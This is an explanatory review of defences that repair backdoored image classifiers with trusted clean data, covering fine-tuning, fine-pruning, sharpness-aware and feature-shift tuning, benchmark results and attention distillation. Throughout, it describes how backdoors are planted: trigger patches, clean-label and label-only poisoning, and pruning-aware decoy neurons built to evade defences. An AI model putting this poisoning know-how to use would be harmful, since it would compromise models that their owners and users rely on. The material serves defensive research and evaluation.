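# Removing backdoors from neural networks with trusted clean data: fine-tuning, distillation, selective amnesia and the cost of the data

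## What a backdoor is and what clean-data repair assumes

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants before the network goes into use. The network works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives the answer the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small patch in the corner of a photograph, a faint reflection across the whole picture or a phrase in a text. Researchers described the first such attacks in 2017 and published the first countermeasures a year later. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences in *SoK* and found that nearly 60% of the methods are applied only after training, to a model that may already contain a backdoor.

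One family of these methods repairs the model by training it further on a small collection of examples that the defender trusts, called the clean set. How well this works depends on the training method and on whether the set is actually clean.

### How a backdoor gets in

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers. Training adjusts them in small steps until the network's answers on a large set of labelled examples come close to the labels. An attacker who can add examples to that set can teach the network an extra rule, and poisoning the data like this is the most common way to plant a backdoor. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) lists two other ways, controlling the training procedure and directly changing a pretrained model. The TrojanNet attack changes the model directly. The attacker trains a small separate network to recognise the trigger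 and merges it into the victim's model. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses TrojanNet as one of the attacks for testing its repair method, SEAM.

These routes exist because training is expensive and few people do all of it themselves. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who outsources training, or who downloads a pretrained model and adapts it. The user tests the resulting model on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough.

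Their smallest experiment shows how little that check catches. An honestly trained network recognised 99.5% of handwritten digits correctly. The attacker copied randomly chosen training images, added one bright pixel in the bottom right corner (always dark in the ordinary images), gave the copies a chosen label, and trained the network on the mixture. In one version, every 1 with the bright pixel was labelled 5. Gu and his co-authors tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one.

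Research on repair relies on two measures throughout. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, which a defender wants to keep high. In the worst of the 90 cases, the backdoored network made 17 more mistakes per 10,000 ordinary images than the network without the backdoor, and in some cases it made fewer. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that get the attacker's chosen output, which a defender wants to make low. Here the trigger failed on at most 9 images in 10,000, so the ASR was at least 99.91%.

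Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give ASR a formal definition:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, f the model and t the target label. The condition y ≠ t excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, since the model should label them t with or without a backdoor. Some attacks work only on inputs from one source class, and Zhu and colleagues compute ASR for these attacks on the source class alone, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Even a perfect repair would probably not bring ASR to exactly zero, because a classifier without a backdoor also misclassifies a few images, some of them into the target class.

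Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test images contain no triggers, so they measure only ACC, which looks normal. To measure ASR, the tester would already have to know the trigger. The same problem appeared in a more worrying setting when Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector with a yellow square as the trigger. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

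### Poisoned labels, poisoned inputs, or both

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) sort poisoning attacks by whether the attacker alters the label, the input, or both. This matters for repair because it determines what a person checking the data might notice.

The digit attack alters both the images and their labels, and the false labels make it easier to detect. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, then used it to score a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how probable it found each image's label. The poisoned images tended to score low. The 300 lowest-scoring images included about 20 of them, only a fifth of the total, but a few images obviously mislabelled as birds are enough to make someone suspicious.

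A clean-label attack alters inputs but leaves their labels correct. Simply adding the trigger to pictures of the target class, say birds, hardly works. Even at 25% poisoning, Turner and his co-authors got an attack success rate above 50% for only one class, because a network that can recognise the bird can classify the picture without learning the trigger. They therefore made the bird harder to recognise. One technique uses an image generator to blend the bird slightly towards another class. Another computes the small change in pixel values that most increases the error of a separately trained classifier. A person still sees a correctly labelled bird, but the network learns to rely on the trigger because it is the easier cue, and then classifies any picture with the trigger as a bird.

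Inspecting labels does not reveal clean-label poison, because the labels are correct. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that automated checks for mismatches between image and label work well against mislabelled poison but can miss clean-label poison. Defences have also been tested less against clean-label poison. Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations still use attacks with false labels and visible triggers.

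An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training labels, which once seemed only to reduce a model's accuracy. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) corrupted 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reached an ASR of 99.4% while clean accuracy fell by 1.8%. In their method, FLIP, the attacker first privately trains "expert" models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data and records how their weights change. The attacker then searches for labels on the original images that would push a new network along the same path, and rounds the result to ordinary class labels. The victim trains on unaltered photographs and never sees the trigger. The false labels need not follow one simple pattern. For an attack meant to make a model classify trucks as deer, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*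 (2026) reports 1,500 changed labels, of which 1,297 were on truck images and 1,209 were "deer".

### The defender's position

The defender in this research has the finished model and can change its weights, but does not know the trigger or the target label and may not know whether a backdoor exists. Blind removal, which Zhu and colleagues call "blind unlearning", repairs the model without this knowledge. The alternative is to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the model on triggered images with correct labels, which fails whenever the reconstruction fails. A successful repair brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero and keeps accuracy on clean data (ACC) close to what it was before.

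Clean-data repair assumes that the attacker may have had full control during training but has none afterwards. Zhu and his co-authors defend this assumption by arguing that an attacker who still controlled the model could simply alter its answers and would not need a backdoor. That seems right for the model but is less convincing for the data, because the defender may draw the clean set from the same public source of training images that the attacker poisoned.

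The defender does have a small clean set. In the main tests of *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) assume it holds 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues consider the assumption of a clean set realistic because users usually keep test data for judging a model, and because public benchmarks such as ImageNet come with checksums that reveal tampering. But a matching checksum shows only that nobody altered the file after publication, not that the original images were clean. Abad and colleagues call a trusted holdout set the field's standard assumption, but they consider access to clean samples of the original training data unrealistic for people who download models from public repositories.

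### Why the defender does not start again

A defender with trusted images could discard the suspect model and train a new one on them, but a small set yields a much less accurate model. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a common image network, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and reached 92.21% accuracy with all the training data and 71.79% with a tenth of it. On a dataset of traffic signs, accuracy fell from 97.31% to 72.12%. They also report a fall from 94.43% to 31.25% on handwritten digits, but that is so steep for such an easy task that the small run probably went wrong in some other way. SEAM did better than training from scratch on the same amount of clean data.

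The suspect model is worth saving because it has learned from far more examples than the defender has. Most of the features it learned for edges, shapes and objects are sound, and a repair should keep them while removing the backdoor. Collecting enough clean data to replace the model would mean rebuilding the training set under trusted conditions.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and forgetting

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, here on the clean set. The defender runs a batch of clean images through the model, measures how far its answers are from the labels (the loss), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. No step targets the backdoor, but the defender hopes it will fade as the weights change. Zhu and colleagues explain that it may not, because a well-trained backdoored model already classifies nearly all clean images correctly, so the loss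 is small, the weights hardly change, and the backdoor survives. The defender can force larger changes, but Li and colleagues warn that the model can then fit the few clean examples too closely and get worse at everything else.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs or inner activations of another, the teacher. It began as a way to compress one or more large networks into a smaller one. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the repair method of Li and his co-authors, instead uses two networks of the same size. The student is the backdoored model, and the teacher is a copy of it that has been fine-tuned on the clean set. The student trains on the same clean images to give the correct label and to match the teacher's pattern of activations in the intermediate layers. These activations provide much more information about each image than its label does, including which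 parts of the picture the network responds to.

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an earlier task when a network is trained on a new one. Both tasks depend on the same weights, so learning the new one overwrites what the network learned for the old one. Forgetting occurs when the new task has similar inputs but requires different outputs. Zhu and colleagues measure it by summing the squared differences between the model's outputs on a set of inputs before and after the new training. It is a long-standing problem in lifelong learning, and Li and colleagues attribute to it the accuracy that a model can lose when fine-tuned on a small dataset. In SEAM, the defender causes it deliberately by training the model on wrong labels until it loses both the real task and the backdoor, then reteaches the real task with correctly labelled clean data.

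### What "clean" has to mean

A clean data set must contain no triggers, and its labels must be correct. Its examples must also come from the same distribution as the real task, so they should look like the inputs the model will receive in use.

Erasing a backdoor relies on the clean set being free of triggers. If the set includes triggered images with the target label, training on it strengthens the link between trigger and label that it should weaken. In NAD this can happen twice, because the teacher and student learn from the same set. In SEAM it can happen at the reteaching stage, where the model may relearn the backdoor along with the real task. Zeng and colleagues found that sets defenders assemble from untrusted data often contain poisoned samples.

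Correct labels protect the model's real task, since fine-tuning, distillation and SEAM's reteaching stage all train towards them. SEAM's forgetting stage is the exception, as it replaces the labels with wrong ones. There is little direct evidence on how many label errors a repair can tolerate. The nearest measurement from Zeng and his co-authors is for MW-Net, which uses a small trusted set to guide training on data with many false labels. Accuracy dropped from 91.18% to 81.84% when 20 of the 100 trusted labels were wrong. Training on mislabelled data is a different task from removing a backdoor, so this result is only a hint.

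A defender who selects the clean set from suspect training data has to check each example for both a false label and a trigger, because a poisoned example may have only one of them. A clean-label poison carries a trigger even though its label is correct, and a FLIP poison has a false label without any trigger.

The match in distribution mainly protects ACC. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 model on clean sets from several sources, each 5% of the size of the training data:

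| Source of the clean set | ACC after repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original dataset | 88.72% | 1.90% |
| Same kind of images, brightness altered | 88.23% | 1.57% |
| Synthetic images | 86.19% | 3.23% |
| ImageNet photographs, reduced in size | 76.42% | 1.67% |

The backdoor, a simple patch of the BadNets type, almost disappeared every time, but using the foreign photographs lowered accuracy by 12 points. Results with other attacks were less consistent, and unfamiliar images sometimes helped. Fine-tuning on images the model had already seen in training worked poorly against a trigger blended faintly into the whole picture. New images worked better, probably because they pushed the weights further from where the attacker had left them. Wei and colleagues also found that, with mismatched data, repairs that change only a small part of the model lowered accuracy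 somewhat less than fine-tuning did.

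## Plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning

The simplest repair is to train the network further on clean data, an idea about as old as the attacks. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, considered a company that buys a trained network from a vendor and cannot see how the vendor trained it. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, and to give a chosen answer for any 4 printed in a computer font. The printed 4s were the trigger, and they produced the chosen answer 99.2% of the time.

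The three researchers then continued training the networks with up to 12,000 ordinary, correctly labelled digits, a fifth of the original training set. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped below 10% after about 10,000 images and reached 5.9% at 12,000. Part of that 5.9% probably reflects correct classification rather than a backdoor, because one of the ten networks had 4 as its target, which is the correct reading of a printed 4.

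Clean accuracy (ACC) fell by about two points. An eleventh network, which had never had a backdoor, also lost about two points after the same retraining, so the loss came mostly from retraining on a small sample rather than from removing the backdoor. Few later studies ran this control, which limits how far their figures for the accuracy lost in a repair can be trusted.

### Prune first, then fine-tune

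Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, objected that the 2017 retraining had been tried only on handwritten digits, a task too easy to be representative of real ones. They rebuilt three published attacks on larger networks. One made a face-recognition network identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. Another used a noise pattern to make a speech network classify each spoken digit as the next one up. The third used a Post-it note to make a detector misclassify traffic signs.

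Their method builds on an observation from BadNets. Each neuron in a network outputs a number, its activation, and many neurons output zero on ordinary inputs. Some of these dormant neurons become active when the trigger is present. The defender takes three steps:

1. Run the clean set through the model and record the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that detect patterns in the input.
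2. Remove these neurons one at a time, quietest first, and measure ACC after each removal. Stop when it has fallen by a set amount, four percentage points in these tests.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean set.

The first neurons removed are dormant on every input, so removing them has no effect. Pruning then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and ASR drops sharply while ACC stays stable. In the three tests, this happened after 68% to 82% of the layer had been removed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see this drop, and so keeps pruning until ACC starts to fall. Pruning alone lowered ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

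The third step is there because an attacker may know about the second. Such an attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into the neurons that are left, and then puts the pruned ones back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay quiet. A defender who prunes the quietest neurons removes only the decoys. On the face network, ACC had fallen below 23% before pruning had any effect on this backdoor. But the backdoor now uses the same neurons as the real task, so fine-tuning on clean data changes them. The table gives the ASR that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg measured against the ordinary attack and the pruning-aware one:

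| Task and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered ACC by at most 0.2 points and took minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days. The traffic-sign figures look high partly because any wrong answer counts as a success for that attack. Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor completely but hardly weakened the ordinary traffic-sign one. Results also varied between attacks in later tests.

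### Why a backdoor survives fine-tuning

As a formula, each step of fine-tuning is

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here L is the loss on a batch of clean images, ∇L(w) is its gradient (how much the loss would change with each weight), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, its weights don't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and fine-tuning doesn't change them. This is how Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg explain the backdoors that survived in their tests.

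That argument covers only backdoors in dormant neurons. The SEAM paper offers a broader explanation, that a model which already fits the clean images barely changes when fine-tuned on them. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed and tested the same idea in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They poisoned 10% of a CIFAR-10 model's training data using the Blended attack, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. They then fine-tuned the backdoored model for 100 passes over 2,500 clean images. ACC fell from 93.44% to 92.48%, and ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

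Fine-tuning had barely changed the weights in the last convolutional layer. The experimenters knew the trigger, so they could also rank the layer's 512 neurons by how strongly each responded to it. The gradients were small for all the neurons, and no larger for those most involved in the backdoor than for the rest.

Their tests also cast doubt on the original explanation of fine-pruning. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning alone lowered accuracy by roughly ten points and left ASR above 97% in seven cases. Fine-tuning the pruned models then brought ASR below 22% in seven cases. So pruning had not removed the backdoor, yet fine-tuning worked much better after pruning than without it. Perhaps the damage from pruning raised the loss on clean images, which gave fine-tuning larger errors to correct.

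Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, also doubt that defenders can find the neurons responsible for a backdoor. The ideal measure of a neuron's role is its trigger-activated change, the average difference in its activation with and without the trigger. Defenders cannot compute this without the trigger, and the substitutes that use clean data, including fine-pruning's search for neurons with low activation on clean inputs, often agree poorly with it.

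### Larger steps and rarer poison

If fine-tuning moves the weights too little, a higher learning rate can move them further. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 models at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The higher rates helped slightly against the Blended attack but lowered ACC by more than the researchers considered acceptable.

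The share of poisoned training data made a much bigger difference. Fine-tuning worked when the attacker had poisoned 10% or 20% of the images, and mostly failed at 5% or less. With 1% poisoning, a BadNets patch still succeeded 99.83% of the time after fine-tuning. To explain this, Min and colleagues used two-dimensional plots of the features, the activations that the network passes to its final classifying layer. At 10% poisoning, triggered images formed their own group, but at 1% they were mixed in with genuine images of the target class, so small adjustments could not separate the two. Such plots can mislead, but the repairs based on them worked.

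Min and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning copes with the Blended attack at 10% poisoning is the less secure half of their result. Zhu, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned against the same attack at the same poisoning rate and were left with an ASR of 82.22%, though the two groups used slightly different networks and training settings. A larger clean set does not reliably help. In the tests by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning on 5% of the training data reduced the ASR of the Trojan attack to 35.50%, while fine-tuning on 10% left it at 99.61%.

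### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

FT-SAM, the repair that Zhu, Wei and colleagues propose, changes what fine-tuning minimises. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an existing training technique that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if someone disturbs them slightly. FT-SAM applies it to the clean set:

min over w of [ max over ε of L(w + ε) ], with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

The disturbance ε is added to the weights, and ρ limits its size. T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, which allows larger weights a larger disturbance. The method uses this matrix because neurons with large weights tended to respond most to the trigger.

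Each update has two parts. The defender first computes the disturbance that would raise the loss most on the current batch:

ε = ρ T²∇L(w) / ‖T∇L(w)‖

The defender then calculates the gradient at the disturbed weights w + ε and uses it to update the original weights w. Even if the model fits the clean images almost perfectly at w, it fits them worse at w + ε, so the gradient there is not close to zero. In the experiments, the gradients were also larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor, and those neurons changed most.

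With 2,500 clean images, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 95.71% to 2.47%. With only 500, it still reduced the ASR of the Blended attack to 3.01%, compared with 87.98% for ordinary fine-tuning, though its ACC was about 1.3 points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR to 1.16% but lowered ACC from 56.35% to 52.18%.

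### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues instead force the features to change. They divide the network into a feature extractor and a final linear classifier. They first replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, froze them, and retrained only the extractor. Across four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average attack success rate was 15.11%, compared with 74.36% for plain fine-tuning, but clean accuracy fell from 94.68% to 91.81%.

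Feature Shift Tuning (FST) also starts from a random classifier, but trains both parts together:

min over θ and w of [ average loss on the clean set + α⟨w, w_ori⟩ ], with ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖

The compromised classifier has weights w_ori, and the new one has weights w. Their inner product, ⟨w, w_ori⟩, is large when the two point the same way, so adding it to the loss pushes the new classifier away from the old one, and the extractor has to change its features to keep the predictions correct. α sets the strength of the push. After every step, the defender rescales w to the length of w_ori, because otherwise training could lower the objective indefinitely by making w longer in the opposite direction.

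On CIFAR-10, the clean set was 1,000 images, or 2% of the training data, and the repair took ten passes over it. Min and colleagues tested seven attacks, nearly all at poisoning rates between 0.5% and 5%. Average ASR fell from 87.81% to 0.52%, and ACC from 94.06% to 93.07%. Even with 50 clean images, overall ASR stayed below 2%. In one network whose classifier had several layers, applying FST to the last layer alone failed, and they had to extend it to the whole classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, with a different and more accurate network than the one used for FT-SAM, FST nearly eliminated the backdoors but lowered ACC from 85.22% to 79.67%.

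Their comparison also shows FT-SAM doing poorly, with an average ASR of 22.09% on CIFAR-10, but they tested their own simplified version because the FT-SAM code was not yet public. The result leaves open how the original FT-SAM performs against rare poison.

Iwahana and colleagues' fine-tuning method works on the same features. For each class, they calculate the smallest single shift in the features that would make the model assign every clean image to that class. The attacker's target class should need an unusually small shift, because the backdoor makes it easy to move images into that class. They then fine-tune the model to classify images correctly even after that shift. They report better removal than existing methods on three image datasets. The approach assumes one target class, so if an attack sends each class to a different wrong label, no class's shift might be clearly smaller than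 the others.

### Scores on a common benchmark

These results are hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks and settings, so Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a shared code base, *BackdoorBench*. Their July 2024 version has 20 attacks and 32 defences, which they ran on four datasets and four network designs at five poisoning rates, for 11,492 pairings of attack and defence. The defences include plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and FT-SAM, but not FST.

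Zhu, Wei and colleagues used BackdoorBench's default settings, with 10% poisoning and 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the ASR after repair for six of their ten attacks and the average for all ten:

| Attack | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, one target class | 1.70% | 0.84% | 1.63% |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 1.26% | 0.66% | 0.96% |
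| Blended | 82.22% | 8.32% | 4.91% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 93.89% | 21.32% | 3.81% |
| SSBA (a different faint pattern in each image) | 90.04% | 20.27% | 2.80% |
| Clean-label | 10.76% | 78.72% | 3.52% |
| Average of ten attacks | 38.81% | 21.72% | 2.47% |

Almost any defence removes a BadNets patch backdoor, so a defence tested mainly on patches will look more effective than it is. The FT-SAM column needs some caution because Baoyuan Wu leads BackdoorBench and is the corresponding author on the FT-SAM paper.

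Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), a separate group, later reran the older methods on the benchmark with several random seeds in *TARE*. They counted a backdoor as removed if ASR ended at 5% or less. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation removed BadNets in all 11 runs. Against four other attacks, including Blended and the low-frequency one, the three methods together succeeded in 1 run out of 69. The threshold is strict enough that fine-pruning's 8.32% against Blended would count as a failure. Still, one success in 69 is a very poor record for routinely used baselines, and none of these attacks was designed specifically to survive fine-tuning.

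In Xu and colleagues' own test set-up, with 5% poisoning, fine-tuning removed even BadNets in only 1 of 8 runs. They warn against comparing the two set-ups directly, but the result fits Min and colleagues' finding that backdoors are harder to remove when less of the training data is poisoned.

### What a repair costs in accuracy

Researchers usually measure how much a repair harms a model by subtracting its ACC afterwards from its ACC before. Xu and colleagues object that this difference combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect the same training would have on any model. They extend the control from *Neural Trojans* by training a twin of the backdoored model with the same recipe and random seed but essentially no poison, then applying the same defence to it. (BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins were trained on up to ten poisoned images,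 and the researchers discarded any twin with an ASR above 5%.) They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 1.01 points and its clean twin's by only 0.13. Fine-pruning lowered the twin's accuracy by 1.05 points but raised the backdoored model's by about 0.2, so looking only at the backdoored model would miss the harm. Across seven defences, the twin lost between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and an eighth ruined it.

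Some of the published accuracy gains come from a fault in BackdoorBench's settings. Training normally ends with a period at a lower learning rate, which adds a few points of accuracy. For three attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction at pass 100 of a 100-pass run, so it never takes effect. This leaves the backdoored models undertrained, and fine-tuning then improves their accuracy. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the learning-rate schedules of WaNet and BadNets. After the swap, the average change in accuracy across fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation went from +1.84 to −0.78 points for WaNet and from −0.50 to +2.08 points for BadNets.

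The benchmark's combined score hides these gains. The defence effectiveness rating (DER), which Zhu, Wei and colleagues introduced, is

DER = ½ [ max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in ACC) + 1 ]

with both falls written as fractions, so a perfect repair scores 1. Any rise in ACC counts as zero. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite the benchmark, and found two whose claims of costless repair depended on the undertrained models.

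The attack itself, as well as undertraining, can leave a model with low ACC before repair. FT-SAM's average ACC on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.24% before repair to 92.10% after, mainly because two clean-label attacks had left their models at about 84.5%. On the other eight attacks, ACC fell by about half a point on average.

The tare does not change how defences rank against one another on a given attack, since they all start from the same model. It matters more to someone who repairs every downloaded model without knowing which ones are backdoored. If a fraction p of the models are, the average cost is

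(1 − p) × tare + p × cost on a backdoored model

and when backdoors are rare, the tare is nearly the whole of it. By this measure plain fine-tuning is very cheap, though it leaves most of the harder backdoors in place.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Xu and colleagues found that fine-pruning a model with no backdoor lowered its accuracy by 3.79 points when the clean set was 1% of the training data, and by 0.28 points when it was all of the training data.

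## Neural Attention Distillation

Plain fine-tuning often fails because the backdoored model already classifies the clean images correctly, so there is little error to correct. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), developed by Li and colleagues, adds a second source of error on the same images. The model must also match a fine-tuned copy of itself in where its activations are strongest.

### The two steps

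The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model, which becomes the teacher, and then trains the original model as the student. The teacher's weights stay fixed during this step. The student's loss combines its classification error with the distance between its attention maps and the teacher's. Afterwards, the defender keeps only the student.

"Attention" here means something simpler than the attention mechanism in language models. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. NAD squares every number and adds up the channels to get a single grid, the attention map:

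A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

F is the layer's output and Fᵢ is its i-th channel. The map has large values wherever the layer responds strongly, in whichever channel, and squaring gives extra weight to the strongest responses. At a given layer, the distance between teacher (T) and student (S) is

D = ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The total loss, averaged over the clean set, is

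L = CE + β(D₁ + D₂ + D₃)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the student gives the correct label a high probability. The three distances are measured after each of the network's three main groups of layers. The weight β sets how much the maps count compared with the labels.

Suppose a layer has two channels and divides the image into four quarters. The table shows the student's activations on one clean image, the map they produce, and a map from the teacher:

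| Quarter | Student, channel 1 | Student, channel 2 | Student's map | Teacher's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The student's map has length √(16 + 1 + 0 + 64) = 9, so dividing by it gives 0.44, 0.11, 0 and 0.89. The teacher's has length 3 and becomes 0.67, 0.67, 0 and 0.33. The distance between the two normalized maps is 0.82. Training can reduce this distance by weakening the student's response in the bottom right relative to the top. Doubling all the student's activations would not change it, because the division removes the overall scale.

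For the same reason, summing the channels should work as well as averaging them. But against a BadNets patch, Li and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.89% after summing absolute values and 12.28% after averaging them. With squares, the ASR was 4.21% after summing and 4.60% after averaging. Summing and averaging produce the same normalised map, so these differences must come from chance or from some detail of the code. Differences of a few points between single runs therefore mean little in these experiments.

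Combining the channels into attention maps did matter. ASR stayed at 98.44% when the student had to match the teacher's raw activations channel by channel, but fell to 3.81% when it matched the maps.

### Why an infected teacher can help

The teacher starts as a copy of the infected model, and fine-tuning may leave much of the backdoor in it. *BeDKD* (2025), a paper on defending text classifiers, warns that ordinary distillation from a poisoned teacher can pass on the backdoor along with the task. So it is not obvious how NAD's student can end up cleaner than its teacher.

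Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning weakens the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthens its response to ordinary features, even when the backdoor survives. The student learns this shift from the teacher in addition to what it learns from the labels. Their attention maps partly support this explanation. On an image with a patch in the corner, the backdoored model's activations concentrate on the patch, and after NAD the deepest map shows almost no response there.

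They also argue that the maps help to correct backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate, because every channel contributes to the map. This seems wrong for neurons that are completely silent. By the chain rule, the correction to a channel's activation is

∂D/∂Fᵢ = ∂D/∂A × 2Fᵢ

which is zero when Fᵢ is zero. A neuron that is silent on every clean image gets no correction from its map, just as it gets none in plain fine-tuning. The argument can still hold for backdoor neurons that respond weakly to clean images.

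A simpler explanation is that NAD changes the weights more. The student can label images correctly and still have a nonzero distance to the teacher, and β can make that distance count heavily. Li and colleagues set β to 10,000 and 20,000 in one set of tests. At 10,000, a distance of only 0.001 adds 10 to the loss, while guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3. The attention term would therefore dominate the loss early in training. In the BadNets test with summed squares, clean accuracy (ACC) fell from 85.86% to 47.25% after one pass through the clean set, and ASR fell to 1.36%. ACC recovered to 77.91% after the second pass and 81.55% after the fifth, while the backdoor stayed weak.

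Li and colleagues also varied which models served as teacher and student. ASR fell only slightly when the original backdoored model was the teacher and its fine-tuned copy the student, but fell sharply when the fine-tuned model filled both roles. A teacher trained from scratch on the clean set also worked, and did better than the usual teacher against one of the six attacks, but the student lost much more accuracy.

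So the teacher has to differ from the backdoored model, but it does not have to be very accurate. In another test, five teachers of different sizes, trained from scratch on 5% of the data, were 61% to 65% accurate. Their students reached between 74.53% and 79.07%, with an ASR below 5% against BadNets. The students could outperform their teachers because they kept most of what they had learned from the full training set. Even with 20% of the data available, a fine-tuned teacher was the better choice, because training the teacher from scratch lowered ASR by only a further 0.15 points and lowered ACC by another 2.5 points.

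Neither longer training nor repeated distillation helped. When training ran for 20 passes, the student began to overfit to its teacher, which was only partly cleaned. Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images levels off, which took about five passes. When they repeated the whole distillation five times, ASR fell no further and sometimes rose by about two points, perhaps because the later rounds drew the student's activations back towards the trigger. Both results suggest that the student ends up cleaner than the teacher partly because it copies the teacher incompletely.

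### The main experiment

Li and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks on WRN-16-1, a small image network. Five of the attacks used CIFAR-10, and the sixth, Refool, used GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The attacker poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training data. Every defence used 5% of the training data as a clean set, and NAD trained the student on it for ten passes.

The comparison included plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair (MCR), which searches for a clean model along a curve between two backdoored ones. The table shows the ASR:

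| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 17.18% | 99.73% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
| Trojan (patch computed from the network) | 100% | 71.76% | 41.00% | 41.25% | 19.63% |
| Blend (faint noise over the image) | 99.97% | 36.60% | 93.62% | 64.33% | 4.04% |
| Clean-label | 99.21% | 75.08% | 29.88% | 32.95% | 9.18% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 99.91% | 9.18% | 74.26% | 1.62% | 2.52% |
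| Refool (reflections) | 95.16% | 14.38% | 63.49% | 8.76% | 3.18% |
| Average | 99.04% | 37.36% | 67.00% | 25.59% | 7.22% |

NAD lowered average ACC from 83.50% to about 80.8%, a drop of 2.66 points, compared with 2.89 to 3.69 points for the other methods. Because these drops are similar, NAD's advantage is almost entirely in removing backdoors. Its weakest result was against the Trojan attack, where about one triggered image in five still got the attacker's label.

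Randomly cropping, flipping and masking the images contributed some of the repair. Li and colleagues suggest that the black borders left by cropping may resemble a black-and-white patch, so that the model unlearns the trigger by accident. But masking alone left an average attack success rate of 59.80%, and blending pairs of training images left 69.69%.

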